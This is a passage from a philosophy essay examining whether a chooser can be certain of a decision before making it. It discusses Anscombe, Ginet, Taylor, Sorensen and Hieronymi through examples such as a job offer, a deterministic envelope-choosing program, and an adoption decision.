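# Can a chooser know its own decision before making it?

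## Deciding, predicting and the claim to be examined

Many philosophers hold that nobody can be certain what they will decide while they are still deciding, even if someone else can predict the decision correctly. The thesis belongs to the philosophy of action, the study of what it is to intend, choose and act, but it also matters in decision theory and theology. Decision theorists argue over whether a person weighing two options may also estimate how likely she is to take each. In theology, the thesis bears on divine omniscience. Pendergraft observes in *Against deliberation restrictions* that many theists believe both that God knows all truths and that nobody can deliberate while knowing how the deliberation will end. Together these beliefs seem to require an exception to what God knows. Pendergraft thinks philosophers have taken the second belief for granted too easily. Hunt (2008) reports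 in *Omniprescient Agency* that a suitably qualified version of it has struck many philosophers as "about as secure a truth as one is likely to find in this life".

Suppose a firm has offered Ada a job, and she must accept or refuse by noon. If she doesn't answer, the offer lapses, which amounts to refusing. At ten o'clock she has not decided, but a friend who knows her well is certain she will accept, and is right. So at ten the friend knows something about Ada's decision that Ada apparently does not know, and perhaps could not know.

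### Evidence that she will, reasons to do it

If asked why Ada will take the job, the friend will cite evidence: she has complained about her present post for a year and has never turned down harder work. If asked at half past eleven, once she has made up her mind, Ada will give the work, the salary and the shorter train ride as reasons to accept. The friend's prediction and Ada's decision lead them to the same belief, that Ada will have a new job that afternoon.

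Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, refused to base this difference on intuition or introspection. Grammar doesn't settle it either, because the same sentence, such as her example "I am going to fail this exam", can express either an intention or what she calls an estimate of the future. She proposed looking instead at the justification, if any, that the speaker would give. A speaker who is making an estimate will offer evidence, while a speaker who is expressing an intention will offer reasons for acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, gives an example of each for the exam sentence: "I've failed every other one in this class" is evidence, and "I really want to annoy my parents" is a reason for acting. Anscombe used the word "prediction" broadly, to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates. It is more convenient to use it narrowly, for a view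 of what someone will do that rests on evidence or calculation and not on reasons for doing it.

The same fact can serve as evidence for a prediction or as a reason for a decision. Marušić and Schwenkler point out in *Intending is Believing* that a student might cite the difficulty of a test as a sign that she will fail it, or might choose to fail it because it is so difficult, perhaps to prove a point. The firm's reputation for hard problems works the same way in Ada's case. Her friend treats it as a sign of what she will do, since hard problems have always drawn her, while Ada may treat it as something good about the job. Her friend is using the fact to answer whether Ada will accept, which anyone can ask, while Ada is using it to answer whether to accept, which, as Hieronymi (2026) stresses in *Prediction and Decision*, only the chooser can settle.

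Speaks notes an awkward case, in which someone says she is going to fail and, when asked why, answers "Because I always do what I want". Her answer looks like evidence because it generalises about her past conduct, yet she has plainly expressed an intention. Speaks seems right to reply that the generalisation supports the conclusion only if we assume she already intends to fail, so evidence of this sort comes after the decision and depends on it.

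Predictions and decisions also go wrong in different ways. Anscombe imagines a man going round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. Likewise, if Ada refuses, her friend held a false belief, but if she decides to accept and then forgets to ring the firm, the fault is in what she did.

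Nobody disputes that at half past eleven Ada may well be certain that she will accept. Her certainty results from her decision, and philosophers who follow Anscombe call it practical knowledge, meaning knowledge of what one will do that comes from having decided to do it. Marušić and Schwenkler go further and hold that Ada's intention is itself a belief, one she holds because accepting seems worthwhile to her. On their view, her decision and her friend's prediction have the same content and differ only in their grounds. Many philosophers reject that view, but the dispute about certainty does not depend on it. That dispute is about whether Ada could have been certain at ten, before she decided.

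### Fixed by causes, still undecided

The fact that Ada has not decided does not by itself show that there is nothing yet to be certain about. That inference depends on the matter still being open, but "open" can mean several things, and on one common picture of the world Ada's choice is not open in every sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* loosely defines a world as deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes the way things go thereafter. If our world is deterministic, the state of things last Tuesday already settled that Ada would accept the job. The causes of her acceptance can still include her own two hours of thinking. Determinism does not imply that she would have ended up in the job whatever she did. That would be fatalism, a separate doctrine on which certain events are bound to happen no matter what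 anyone does.

Even if causes fix a decision in advance, it doesn't follow that anyone could have known what it would be. People have confused determinism with predictability at least since the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1820 described an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every object, and to which "nothing would be uncertain". Karl Popper still defined determinism in terms of predictability in 1982. But Laplace's imaginary intelligence looks on with unlimited powers, while a predictor that is part of the world has to measure and calculate. In a chaotic system, even one that follows strict laws, a tiny error in measuring the starting state grows until the forecast is worthless. Predictability doesn't imply determinism either. Parts of a world with some chance in it could be highly predictable, and Ada's friend might be very good at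 predicting her decisions in such a world.

Ada's choice at ten o'clock may therefore be determined, but it is still undecided, meaning that she has not settled it. In *Uncertainty and Control*, Hansson (2017) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, from agentive uncertainty, which a person has when she has not yet made full use of her power to decide something. His test is to replace "I am uncertain" with "I lack knowledge" or "I have not decided" and see which fits. "I am uncertain whether that book is a translation" can become "I lack knowledge on whether it is a translation", but "I have not decided whether it is a translation" is absurd. For "I am uncertain whether I will read the book she gave me", Hansson finds that "I have not decided" fits and "I lack knowledge" sounds peculiar. The kind of uncertainty depends on the person. A teacher and a student may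 both be uncertain about the student's grade, which the student does not know and the teacher has not decided. If Ada's present employer is also wondering whether she will leave, the employer's uncertainty is epistemic and hers is agentive.

The swapping test shows that "uncertain" covers two conditions, but not that someone in one of them is free of the other. The oddness of a phrase is weak evidence that Ada at ten lacks no knowledge. She seems to lack both a decision and the knowledge of what it will be. The philosophers who say she cannot know in advance are in effect linking Hansson's two conditions by claiming that, as long as a chooser's uncertainty is agentive, some of it must also be epistemic. That claim does not follow from the two definitions and needs a separate argument.

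Hansson adds that people are sometimes unsure which condition they are in. His example is a newcomer to a gym who plans to go twice a week and wonders whether to buy a year's membership. If going is up to her now, she can simply decide to go and buy the membership. If it is up to her later selves, she should look at how other beginners fare, and most do not keep it up. Ada's case avoids this complication, since she faces a single choice with a single deadline and has full power to make it.

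### The claim

The claim can now have an exact form: no chooser can, at one time, be certain that it will decide on A and still have that decision to make. ("Chooser" covers whatever person or program has the decision in hand, hence "it".)

The claim is about certainty, which is stricter than confidence, so it allows Ada to think it 99 per cent likely that she will accept. To be absolutely certain of something is to rule out any serious possibility that it is false. Even a probability of one can fall short of this, as Isaac Levi explains in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. The share of heads in an endless run of fair coin tosses converges to a half with probability one, yet a run that never converges remains a serious possibility. Some decision theorists make the stronger claim that a chooser may not assign any probability to her own options, but that is a separate dispute.

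The words "at one time" also matter. It would not be a counterexample if Ada were certain at nine, started to waver at ten and was certain again at half past eleven because she had decided. Hunt builds a similar safeguard into the principle he examines, which concerns what a person knows *prior* to deliberating. But his principle is about knowledge, which has to be true, while a person can be certain and wrong. Foreknowledge of a decision here means a certain and correct belief about what one will decide, held before deciding and not resulting from the decision. An argument that rules out only foreknowledge would establish less than the claim asserts, because Ada could still be certain at ten that she will accept and then refuse at noon.

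Finally, the certainty has to be about the decision. Ada can be certain that she will be out of her office by one o'clock because the caretaker locks the building then. She has no decision to make about that, so her certainty is not puzzling.

### Three readings of "cannot"

The claim might mean that being certain of a decision before making it is a contradiction, like being a married bachelor. On this reading, if Ada is certain at ten, she has already decided, even if she tells herself she hasn't. What she calls certainty is only a strong expectation if she is still undecided.

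A weaker reading of "cannot" is that nothing obliges Ada to believe the prediction, much as in "the court cannot make her testify". Anyone else who had all the friend's evidence would be mistaken to doubt that she would accept, but Ada could see the same evidence before choosing and withhold belief without making a mistake. She could perhaps also become certain without contradicting herself. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who turned to studying the brain, based his case on an asymmetry of this kind between the chooser and everyone else.

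Or the claim might mean that the chooser cannot compute the answer in time. Ada's belief about her decision would be consistent, and she might be as bound by the evidence as anyone else, but she could not reach the conclusion sooner than by going through the decision. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that the decision-making process, even when completely deterministic, makes it unavoidable that a person does not know her final decision until she has thought it through. He offers his proof as a precise version of suggestions by MacKay and Popper, but the match with MacKay's is doubtful. If Ada only lacked time, a friend who had already worked out the answer could solve the problem by telling her, whereas MacKay's asymmetry concerns what happens when someone tells her.

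If it is contradictory to be certain of a decision while still making it, then no chooser can do so, however fast or well informed. Only an analysis of certainty and deciding could establish this, and one coherent case of a chooser doing both at once would refute it. The other two readings concern whether the chooser must believe a prediction of her decision and whether she can compute it in time. The first depends on what evidence can require of the person it is about, and the second on facts about computation, so either reading could still be true even if there is no contradiction.

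### The envelope program

Ada is hard to reason about because nobody can inspect her deliberation and say exactly when it ends. A deterministic program can take her place and choose between the left and right envelopes. It receives a list of the cheques in each, adds up both lists, compares the totals and prints the name of the envelope that holds more. Given the same lists, it always prints the same name.

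Lloyd models decision-makers in general along these lines. His "deciders" are Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer. Given a description of a problem, a decider returns yes, returns no, or runs for ever without answering. Lloyd justifies the model by assuming that physical laws govern decision-making and that a computer can in principle simulate those laws. He does not suggest that anyone could simulate a human being in practice. He also considers deciders with a time limit, which always reach a decision because silence at the deadline counts as a no, as it does at Ada's noon deadline.

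The envelope program is best called undecided until it finishes the computation that fixes its output. This is different from being undetermined, since the code and the lists settle the output before the first addition. Suppose no cheque exceeds 100 pounds, and the program has totalled the left envelope at 900, has reached 200 on the right, and has one more cheque to add. Anyone reading its memory could see that the answer must be left. The program has not yet computed this, because its instructions are to finish adding and then compare, so its choice is still undecided. Once it has compared the totals, the choice is made, even if the printer has yet to start, just as Ada has decided before she picks up the telephone.

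The program's counterpart to certainty is a record of what it treats as settled. Once "the output will be left" is in the record, the program makes no provision for the other case. It could enter this because the comparison came out that way, which corresponds to deciding. It could also enter it before adding up any cheques, because a log shows that a thousand earlier runs on the same two lists all ended in "left", which corresponds to predicting.

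With the log available, lack of time does not stop this program from predicting its decision. This is consistent with Lloyd's result, which applies to any *general* method of predicting deciders and does not rule out predicting easy cases. The charge of contradiction is harder to assess. A programmer can write code that enters "left" on the list of settled matters and then continues the addition. A defender of the claim would have to say either that the entry does not amount to certainty or that the addition no longer decides anything once the entry is made.

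## The argument from what it is to decide

A defender of the claim who wants to explain away the envelope program's early entry of "left" needs an account of what deciding is. In *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958), Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued that making up one's mind ends a kind of uncertainty that evidence does not end.

If Ada investigated herself at ten o'clock as her friend does, she might get a good estimate of what she will do, but she would still have to choose. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, imagines a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. When a companion asks whether he can tell yet which way he will go, he says no, and the reason he gives is that he hasn't made up his mind, not that he lacks information about himself.

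Hampshire thought that wants work in a similar way. In an example reported in The New York Review of Books, someone who says that Oswald wants to escape should be ready to explain how they know. But nobody can sensibly ask Oswald how he knows that he wants to escape, even though he claims to know it.

Suppose Ada announces at ten that she is already certain she will accept. If her certainty comes from her reasons for taking the job, Hampshire and Hart would say that she has made up her mind, even if she tells herself otherwise. If it comes from evidence about herself, they would say that she regards her acceptance as something that will happen to her, like a sneeze, rather than as something up to her. Either way, she has no decision left to make. Their work is the earliest of seven, dating from 1958 to 1986, that Hunt lists as endorsing the principle that nobody can deliberate over what she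 already knows will happen.

### Certain, but still up to her

The weak point is the step from Ada's having good evidence that she will accept to her thinking that her acceptance is outside her control, like a sneeze. Hieronymi argues that this step confuses an outcome's being certain with its being impervious to anything one decides. Our eventual death is both certain and impervious. If a genetic condition has a 30 per cent chance of turning into a terminal illness whatever the patient does, that outcome is impervious but uncertain. Deciding whether the illness will develop makes no more sense than deciding whether to be mortal, so imperviousness alone is enough to make deciding unreasonable.

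Ada's acceptance could be certain without being impervious to her decision. She might be certain that she will accept because she is certain that she will decide to. She would then be foolish to sit back and wait, since the offer lapses at noon if nobody rings the firm. She is certain of what will happen and that her own decision will bring it about, but this leaves open the question of what to do.

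One might object that a person who is deciding must see two possible futures, which she cannot do if she is certain which one is coming. Hieronymi grants that a decision answers a yes-or-no question and so rules out one of two answers. But she denies that anyone has to take an answer seriously to rule it out. When she settles that twice two is four, she does not consider the possibility that it isn't. This example seems too easy to support her point well, because nobody agonises over twice two. She is more convincing when she claims that the future need only be "open" in the sense that it depends on the decision, and that this openness is compatible with certainty.

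Kapitan offers a case against her view. Nadia walks into an ice cream shop believing that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. She also dislikes the taste, fears that it would give her a rash, and believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it. According to Kapitan, she no longer regards chocolate as an open alternative, even though she thinks that eating it depends on her choice. So the fact that an option depends on one's choice does not seem to be enough to make it open. However, Nadia's evidence that she won't choose chocolate consists of her own reasons against choosing it. Anyone who dwells on those reasons has more or less decided already, so the case doesn't show how certainty would affect someone who hasn't decided.

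Hieronymi accepts a version of this point. If Ada predicts her decision by going over the same facts that her friend expects to persuade her, those facts may well persuade her, and she will have decided before she finishes predicting. Hampshire and Hart's argument is therefore strong when the certainty comes from the chooser's own view of her reasons. Testing the rest of their argument requires a chooser whose certainty comes from something else, such as the word of a friend she trusts.

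### From "I cannot know it" to "it has no cause"

Four years after Hampshire and Hart, Carl Ginet used the same idea to prove something much larger. The two premises of his paper *Can the Will Be Caused?* (1962), which Sorensen (1982), in *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox*, quotes in full, come to this:

1. It is conceptually impossible for a person to know what she will decide before she decides it.
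2. If it were conceptually possible for a decision to have a cause, it would be conceptually possible for a person to know what she will decide before she decides it.
3. So it is conceptually impossible for a decision to have a cause.

"Conceptually impossible" means ruled out by the concepts themselves. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The conclusion is startling because it would mean that a philosopher could show, just by reflecting on the word "decide", that no physiologist will ever find the causes of a decision.

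Ginet's second premise rests on the natural idea that if certain circumstances are sufficient for Ada's acceptance, then anyone who knew those circumstances and the relevant laws, possibly including Ada, could infer that she will accept. Ginet saw that this might not be true of every cause. Suppose Ada will accept partly because she wants to outdo her sister, but only as long as she doesn't notice this motive. She cannot know the whole cause of her decision in advance, because one part of it is her ignorance of another part. Ginet conceded that such a set of circumstances is as plausible a candidate for the cause as any other. But he thought sets that don't include this kind of ignorance were just as plausible, and his argument needed only one possible cause that Ada could know about.

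Richard Taylor's *Deliberation and Foreknowledge* (1964) gives a parallel argument about deliberation, the weighing that usually comes before a decision. On Sorensen's account, Taylor holds that we deliberate only about what we do not think inevitable, since we can only resign ourselves to the inevitable. He concludes that nobody can know what another person's deliberation will lead them to do. Such knowledge would require evidence of conditions sufficient for the action, and someone could give that evidence to the person deliberating, who could then no longer deliberate. Taylor applies this even to God, who could share his foreknowledge with the man it concerns. Lee (2004), in *Taylor's Deliberation Argument*, reduces the argument to three premises: we can deliberate about what we will do; we could not if it were possible to know beforehand what we will do; and if determinism is true, it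 is possible to know this. The conclusion is that determinism is false.

The problem is the phrase "possible to know". Perhaps Ada could not go on deliberating if she *knew* that she would accept, but it doesn't follow that she cannot deliberate when that knowledge is merely available, say in a sealed letter from her friend. As long as the letter stays sealed, she is in the same position as anyone else making a decision. Determinism implies at most that somebody could know what she will do, so Taylor needs the stronger principle that even available knowledge rules out deliberation, and there is little reason to accept it.

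Taylor's second defence is that a person cannot deliberate while believing that conditions sufficient for her action exist, even if she does not know what they are. But Kapitan points to determinists who say that every phase of their own deliberations has a cause and who still deliberate. They may be inconsistent, but their existence gives us a reason to look for another account of what deliberation requires. Kapitan's hiker example suggests one. When the companion asks whether he is aware of anything that will cause him to take one path, the hiker says no. A determinist could say the same just as honestly, since the hiker is reporting only that he is unaware of such a cause.

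Even if Taylor were right, his conclusion would also be narrower than Ginet's. As Hunt observes, someone who cannot deliberate about what they already know might still be able to *decide* on it, because not every decision follows deliberation. Descartes thought that someone who always saw clearly what was true and good would never need to deliberate.

### A regress and a parody

Some of Ginet's early critics accepted his first premise and attacked his second. Sorensen reports that Andrew Oldenquist, in a reply published in 1964, split the second premise into two steps. Ginet moves from "circumstances A, B and C are sufficient for the decision" to "the chooser can know that they are sufficient", and from there to "the chooser can know the decision in advance". Oldenquist denies that the chooser can know that the circumstances are sufficient.

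Suppose Ada works out from A, B and C that she will accept. Her prediction is a new event in her mind that might affect what she decides. She therefore has to check that A, B and C together with the prediction do not lead to a refusal. If she finds that they don't, her knowledge of this result is another new event that might affect her decision, so she has to check that too, and so on without end. David Gauthier gave much the same argument. He stressed that Ada can know any single law or circumstance on the list but cannot know that the list is complete. Her friend, by contrast, can complete the prediction because he knows that Ada is unaware of it.

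This reply shows how a decision could have causes that other people can know in full but the chooser cannot. But the regress is a problem only if Ada must check the effects of her predictions one at a time. She would not need the endless series of checks if she knew a single general fact about herself that covered them all, for example that she never lets forecasts of her own behaviour sway her. Oldenquist and Gauthier describe an obstacle that Ada may face, but Ginet's second premise is about what is conceptually possible.

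*Fatalism and Deliberation* (1988) compares the arguments of Ginet and Taylor with a parallel argument about scientific discovery, and the comparison damages them more than the regress does. The parallel argument starts from the premise that nobody can discover what is already known. If scientific discoveries had causes, they would be predictable, so it would be possible to know a thing before its discovery. Therefore no scientific discovery has a cause. Nobody will accept this conclusion, yet the argument has the same form as Ginet's and also begins with a plausible remark about the meaning of a word. The mistake is easier to see in this case. Before a society discovers a new element, nobody in it can predict the discovery in full detail, because the prediction would itself be the discovery. Visitors who already knew of the element could predict the discovery and who would make it. The limit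 applies to the people who have yet to make the discovery, and it doesn't show whether their work has causes.

### Truths that one person cannot know

Sorensen turned this diagnosis into a general theory. He calls a proposition an epistemic blindspot for a person at a given time if it is consistent but the person cannot know it then. His model is a sentence that the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous, "It is raining and I do not believe it".

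There is nothing contradictory in what the sentence describes. If Ada is in a windowless room during a shower, it may well be raining without her believing that it is. But she cannot know that this is her situation. Write R for "it is raining", K for "Ada knows that" and B for "Ada believes that", and suppose she did know it:

- K(R and not-BR), by supposition.
- So KR and K(not-BR), because anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them.
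- KR gives BR, because knowing something includes believing it.
- K(not-BR) gives not-BR, because only truths can be known.

Ada cannot know both that it is raining and that she does not believe it is, because she would then both believe and not believe that it is raining. Her friend, standing at the window, can know both facts. So can Ada the next day, when she can say that it was raining and she did not believe it. The situation has ordinary causes, a weather front and a room without windows.

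Ginet's second premise assumes that if anyone could know the causes of Ada's decision and infer the result, she could too, and in time. Moore's sentence is a counterexample to both parts, because a person may be unable to know what someone else can know, or to know now what she can know tomorrow. Sorensen also uses Ginet's first premise against the second. He weakens the first to say that a person cannot know what she will decide *immediately* before she decides it. This is closer to the claim under examination, which also allows Ada to be certain at nine and waver at ten. Ginet has to accept the weaker premise, since his own implies it. But anyone who accepts it has a good reason to rule out all circumstances that would let the chooser know her decision right up to the moment of making it, and Ginet needed those circumstances. Sorensen published this diagnosis as a separate article, *Uncaused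 decisions and pre-decisional blindspots* (1984).

Ada could still read a full and accurate report on her own brain. If Ginet's first premise is true, then as she reads she will doubt the report, make up her mind, or find that she no longer has a decision to make. None of these outcomes would mean that her decision was uncaused.

So the step from "I cannot know it" to "it has no cause" fails. The comparison with Moore's sentence also gives us no reason to believe that Ada cannot know her decision in advance. Moore's sentence is odd because its second half mentions the speaker's lack of belief, and "Ada will accept the job" has no second half. If we add one, to get "Ada will accept the job and does not yet know that she will", Ada cannot know that the whole sentence is true, but this is trivial. She also cannot know that "The train is late and Ada does not know it" is true, though she can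 find out that the train is late.

An example from Sorensen seems to help. Art and Bob are twins who reason perfectly and share all their evidence, and both trust a man called Higher more than a man called Lower. On Monday, Higher tells them that nobody who won the last lottery will believe it until Thursday. On Tuesday, Lower tells them that Art is a winner. Bob can believe both statements, but Art cannot, because he would then believe both that he had won and that no winner believes it yet. Art trusts Higher more, so he concludes that he did not win. Bob thinks that Art did win, and neither has made a mistake. Art's refusal to believe Lower even makes Bob more confident, because Higher's statement implies that a winner would not yet believe he had won.

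"Art is a winner" has no clause about anyone's beliefs, yet Art is the one person who cannot accept it. Ada and her friend could be in the same position if Ada already had good reason to accept, along with Higher's statement, the general truth that no chooser is certain of her decision until she has made it. She would then have to resist her friend's prediction, though everyone else could believe it. But that general truth is the claim in dispute. Sorensen's blindspots show that it could be true even if every decision has a cause, but they don't prove it.

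### If intending includes believing

A proof might come from a theory of intention. Marušić and Schwenkler defend the view that Ada's intention to accept is itself a belief that she will. In *Why Cognitivism?*, Levy distinguishes this strong view from a weaker one, on which an intention need not be a belief but always comes with one. Both views are called cognitivism about intention.

The strong view would make the claim easier to defend. If intending is believing, then deciding whether to accept is forming a belief about whether one will. Someone who is already certain of the answer has no such belief left to form, just as someone who is certain that it is Tuesday cannot then make up her mind that it is. Hieronymi separates the question of what to do from the question of what will happen, but on the strong view the same belief would answer both, and certainty about one would settle the other.

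The weak view helps the defender much less. It implies that if Ada has decided, she believes that she will accept. The defender needs something closer to the reverse, that if she is certain she will accept, she has decided. Even the strong view leaves a gap in the argument, because a person can keep a belief while her grounds for it change. A student may be certain of a theorem because it is in the textbook, then work through the proof and believe it for a better reason. Ada might likewise start out believing that she will accept because of the evidence, and end up believing it because of the merits of the job. If deciding consists in that change of grounds, she could be certain throughout.

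In any case, Levy finds no good reason to accept even the weak view. Its supporters often appeal to the way we talk. "I am going to take the job" can express an intention or a belief, and they explain this by saying that anyone who has the intention also has the belief. Levy replies that the sentence may express an intention directly, as a wince expresses pain, without asserting anything about the future. And if it does assert something, the listener may merely be entitled to assume that the speaker believes it, as listeners usually are when someone makes an assertion.

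To find out which, he adapts Moore's sentence. If every intention included a belief that one will do the thing intended, then deciding to do something without that belief should be as absurd as Moore's sentence, in private thought as well as in conversation. Some familiar cases suggest otherwise. The American philosopher Michael Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that she is forgetful and will probably ride straight past once she starts pedalling. Donald Davidson, another American, describes a man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies but doubts that the impression is getting through. Both seem to have an intention without the matching belief.

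A cognitivist can say that these people intend only to *try*. Levy answers with Richard Holton's remark that the bookshop isn't under siege and nobody doubts that the cyclist can get in. If she may forget to stop, she may also forget to try. Levy thinks such cases can reasonably be read either way, so they aren't refutations, but they do prevent the argument from language from settling the matter.

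Levy also rejects an argument from planning. David Velleman asks why anyone should count on my being in Chicago on Tuesday if I have no view on whether I will be there. Levy replies that others can count on it because I have told them I am going, and that believing I may well be there is enough for my own tentative plans. He also rejects the argument that cognitivism is the best explanation of practical knowledge, because the explanation would extend to what people will do later, and he finds it implausible that they have such special knowledge of that. He concludes that we should suspend judgement about cognitivism until someone produces a better argument.

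Levy's cases don't refute the claim about choosers, because the claim is about what people can be certain of before they decide, and the cyclist has already decided to stop. But the cases do make it unwise to base the claim on cognitivism. If a person can decide without becoming certain of what she will do, then deciding and becoming certain are different things, and it takes further argument to show that she can't become certain before she decides.

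### The first premise on its own

Even if Ginet's conclusion about causes is dropped, decisions may still be uncaused for some other reason. Imlay (1966), in *The Freedom of Intentional Action and the Concept of Responsibility*, defended uncaused decisions by arguing that moral obligation would make no sense without them. But a determinist can then accept Ginet's first premise. Kapitan moved in this direction in a later paper that Hunt discusses, which holds that an action is an open alternative for someone only if she does not know whether she will do it. This condition concerns only what the chooser knows, so it could hold in a deterministic world.

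A defender of the premise still has to support it with Hampshire and Hart's argument. That argument works well when Ada's certainty comes from her own view of the reasons, but it fails when her certainty comes from evidence, because she can then believe both that the outcome is certain and that it depends on her.

Perhaps the defender can do better by asking what certainty requires. To be absolutely certain that she will accept, Ada must rule out refusing as a serious possibility. But as long as she is really deciding, she is prepared to refuse if the reasons favor it, and this looks a lot like treating refusal as a serious possibility. Similarly, suppose the envelope program has "left" on record from the start, but its code still contains an instruction to print "right" when the right-hand total is larger. The program still provides for the other case, so the entry is not certainty. If the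 programmer deletes that instruction, the addition no longer decides what the program prints.

This is a better argument than the one about sneezing, but it may set too high a standard for certainty. Someone can be prepared to refuse if the reasons are bad without thinking that they might be bad. A cashier who is certain that the till holds 200 pounds may count the money again because the shop's rules require it, and she would report a different total if she found one. She is prepared for a result she does not regard as a serious possibility. If she counts as certain, then Ada can be certain in the same way and still be deciding. If she doesn't, then hardly anyone is certain of anything they are still willing to check, and the claim about choosers is true for a reason that has little to do with deciding.

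## Cases of being certain before deciding

Hieronymi offers two cases, which may show more easily than a definition whether someone can be certain in the cashier's way and still be deciding. In *Decision and Prediction*, a talk handout, she describes her target as the view that it is impossible, irrational, unreasonable or at least somehow problematic to decide anything one regards as certain. The claim about choosers is only that this is impossible, so a case that refutes it has to be possible, even if the person in it is a little unreasonable.

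### A trusted forecast and a purchased decision

Hieronymi starts with what she calls the happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they think they should do. For example, a woman may be certain that she will marry her partner because she knows what she cares about and what she finds convincing. A defender of the view that choosers cannot know their decisions in advance will answer that the woman has already decided, so her certainty is practical knowledge. Hieronymi grants this for predictions based on the chooser's own reasons, so she looks for a case in which the certainty comes from something else.

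A woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend or therapist is confident that she will, and she trusts them enough to believe it. "Yes, I know I will," she admits. But she has not yet decided, because the decision is complicated and momentous and she does not yet see the reasons the way they expect she eventually will.

The reply about practical knowledge fails here. If someone asks her why she thinks she will adopt, she will cite her friend's judgement rather than anything good about adopting, so by Anscombe's test her belief is a prediction. She also can't say what made her decide, which she should be able to do if she had decided without noticing.

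The defender may say instead that the woman's certainty in the adoption case is only conditional. This reply fits another of the happy cases, in which a witness is deciding whether to take the stand. Before she decides, she is certain only that she will tell the truth if she takes the stand, and this is one of her reasons for taking it. She is therefore certain about one decision while making another, which the claim allows. But the reply doesn't apply to the adoption case, because the friend has said that the woman will decide to adopt, not just that she will adopt if she decides to.

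The remaining reply is that the woman must set the forecast aside while she decides, or at least move to a different "point of view". The idea comes from Kant, and many philosophers still speak of prediction and decision as two standpoints that nobody can occupy at once. Hieronymi thinks we can explain whatever this metaphor explains better by distinguishing the question whether the woman will adopt from the question whether to adopt. She also thinks that deciding would support the forecast instead of requiring the woman to set it aside. As the woman comes to see the reasons for adopting, her confidence in the forecast could only grow, since her friend evidently knows her well.

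This last remark may help the defender, because confidence that can still grow sounds like less than certainty. Hieronymi may mean only that the woman gains a second ground for the same certainty, like the student with the textbook theorem. But growing confidence seems to fit better with how people trust their friends, and the claim is consistent with a chooser being very confident but not certain.

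Hieronymi's other case gives the chooser firmer grounds for certainty. In a preliminary version, a volunteer in a psychology experiment has a chip in her brain through which neuroscientists can control her thoughts. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. Her belief won't make her walk. To make her walk intentionally, rather than just move her legs for her, the neuroscientists have to make her decide to walk, and she will then walk because of something she sees in favour of it. She still has to make the decision, even if she is certain that she will.

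In the main version, a woman who has trouble keeping up her morning walk pays the neuroscientists a small fee to ensure that she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. A defender of the view that certainty excludes deciding will say that she already decided to walk by paying the fee, so Hieronymi has her change her mind. One morning, before the scientists have intervened, she notices the cold, dreary weather and her warm coffee, thinks that she could walk in the sunny afternoon instead, and decides to stay on the couch. She remains confident that the scientists will get her to change her mind by 7:30. At 7:30 she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk". The defender must now say that by 7:30 she had lost her confidence in the scientists or was no longer aware of it, but nothing in the story gives her a reason for either.

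This case is a counterexample to the claim as stated. At 7:15 she is certain that she will decide to walk, and her certainty doesn't result from having already decided to, since her latest decision was to stay in. But she may not have much left to decide. Unlike the genetic illness, which is impervious to decisions, her walk depends on what she decides. Her decision at 7:30, however, doesn't seem to depend on anything she thinks at 7:15. Hieronymi recommends a "fatalistic attitude" towards impervious outcomes, which means accepting them and planning around them. That seems a sensible attitude for this woman to take towards her own change of mind, for example by putting her boots on in advance.

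In the walking case the certainty is convincing but the deliberation is not, and in the adoption case the reverse is true. It is hard to see why a case could not have both. Suppose Ada's friend has forecast hundreds of her decisions without error, each time by working out how she would weigh the reasons. The friend now forecasts that she will take the job, and Ada no longer regards refusing it as a serious possibility. Her weighing of the reasons would still produce the decision, and if she were going to weigh them differently, her friend would have made a different forecast.

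Kapitan's account of deliberation implies that this description is mistaken somewhere. On his account, Ada regards accepting as open only if she assumes that nothing she believes settles whether she will accept. Suppose she is aware of believing that she will accept. That belief by itself settles the matter, so if she is minimally rational, she no longer regards either accepting or refusing as open. This is a real argument for the defender, but it depends on Kapitan's account of openness, and he calls the choice between that account and its rival largely empirical. He designed it to fit deliberators like his hiker, who had no trusted forecaster, and the case of the woman thinking about adoption may show that the account is too strict.

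### Having a prediction and using it

The advice to set a forecast aside is appealing partly because the probability that someone will make a choice is no reason for or against making it. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, takes this point from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. Suppose someone is wondering whether to get up and judges that she will probably stay in bed. If she counts this as a reason to get up, and it persuades her, she must now think it unlikely that she will stay in bed, so she no longer has that reason. If she counts it as a reason to stay in bed, she forgets that it is up to her to prove the forecast wrong.

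White raises a further and more controversial question: whether the woman on the couch can have such a probability in mind at all while she deliberates. This is a separate question because she can give the forecast no weight when she considers whether to walk and still be certain that it is true.

Forecasts of one's *later* choices, by contrast, can be very useful. The best-known example is Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate, which Schwenkler and Bierson quote in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*. The professor is the best person to review a certain book, and he has the time. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off, and the book would get a very late review or none, which is worse than if he had declined. Hieronymi thinks he should decline, and Schwenkler and Bierson agree that he may reasonably let the forecast influence him if he has no existing obligation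 to write the review. The case is not a counterexample to the claim, because the professor is forecasting whether he will write the review but deciding whether to accept it.

Still, there is something unsatisfactory about him, since writing the review is up to him and he could just decide to do it. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, raises a similar problem about a smoker who decides to quit. She has read that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they succeed, and she has no reason to think she is exceptional. If she believes that she won't smoke again, she goes against the evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, Marušić argues, her decision isn't serious, because she can't sincerely tell her family that she has given up.

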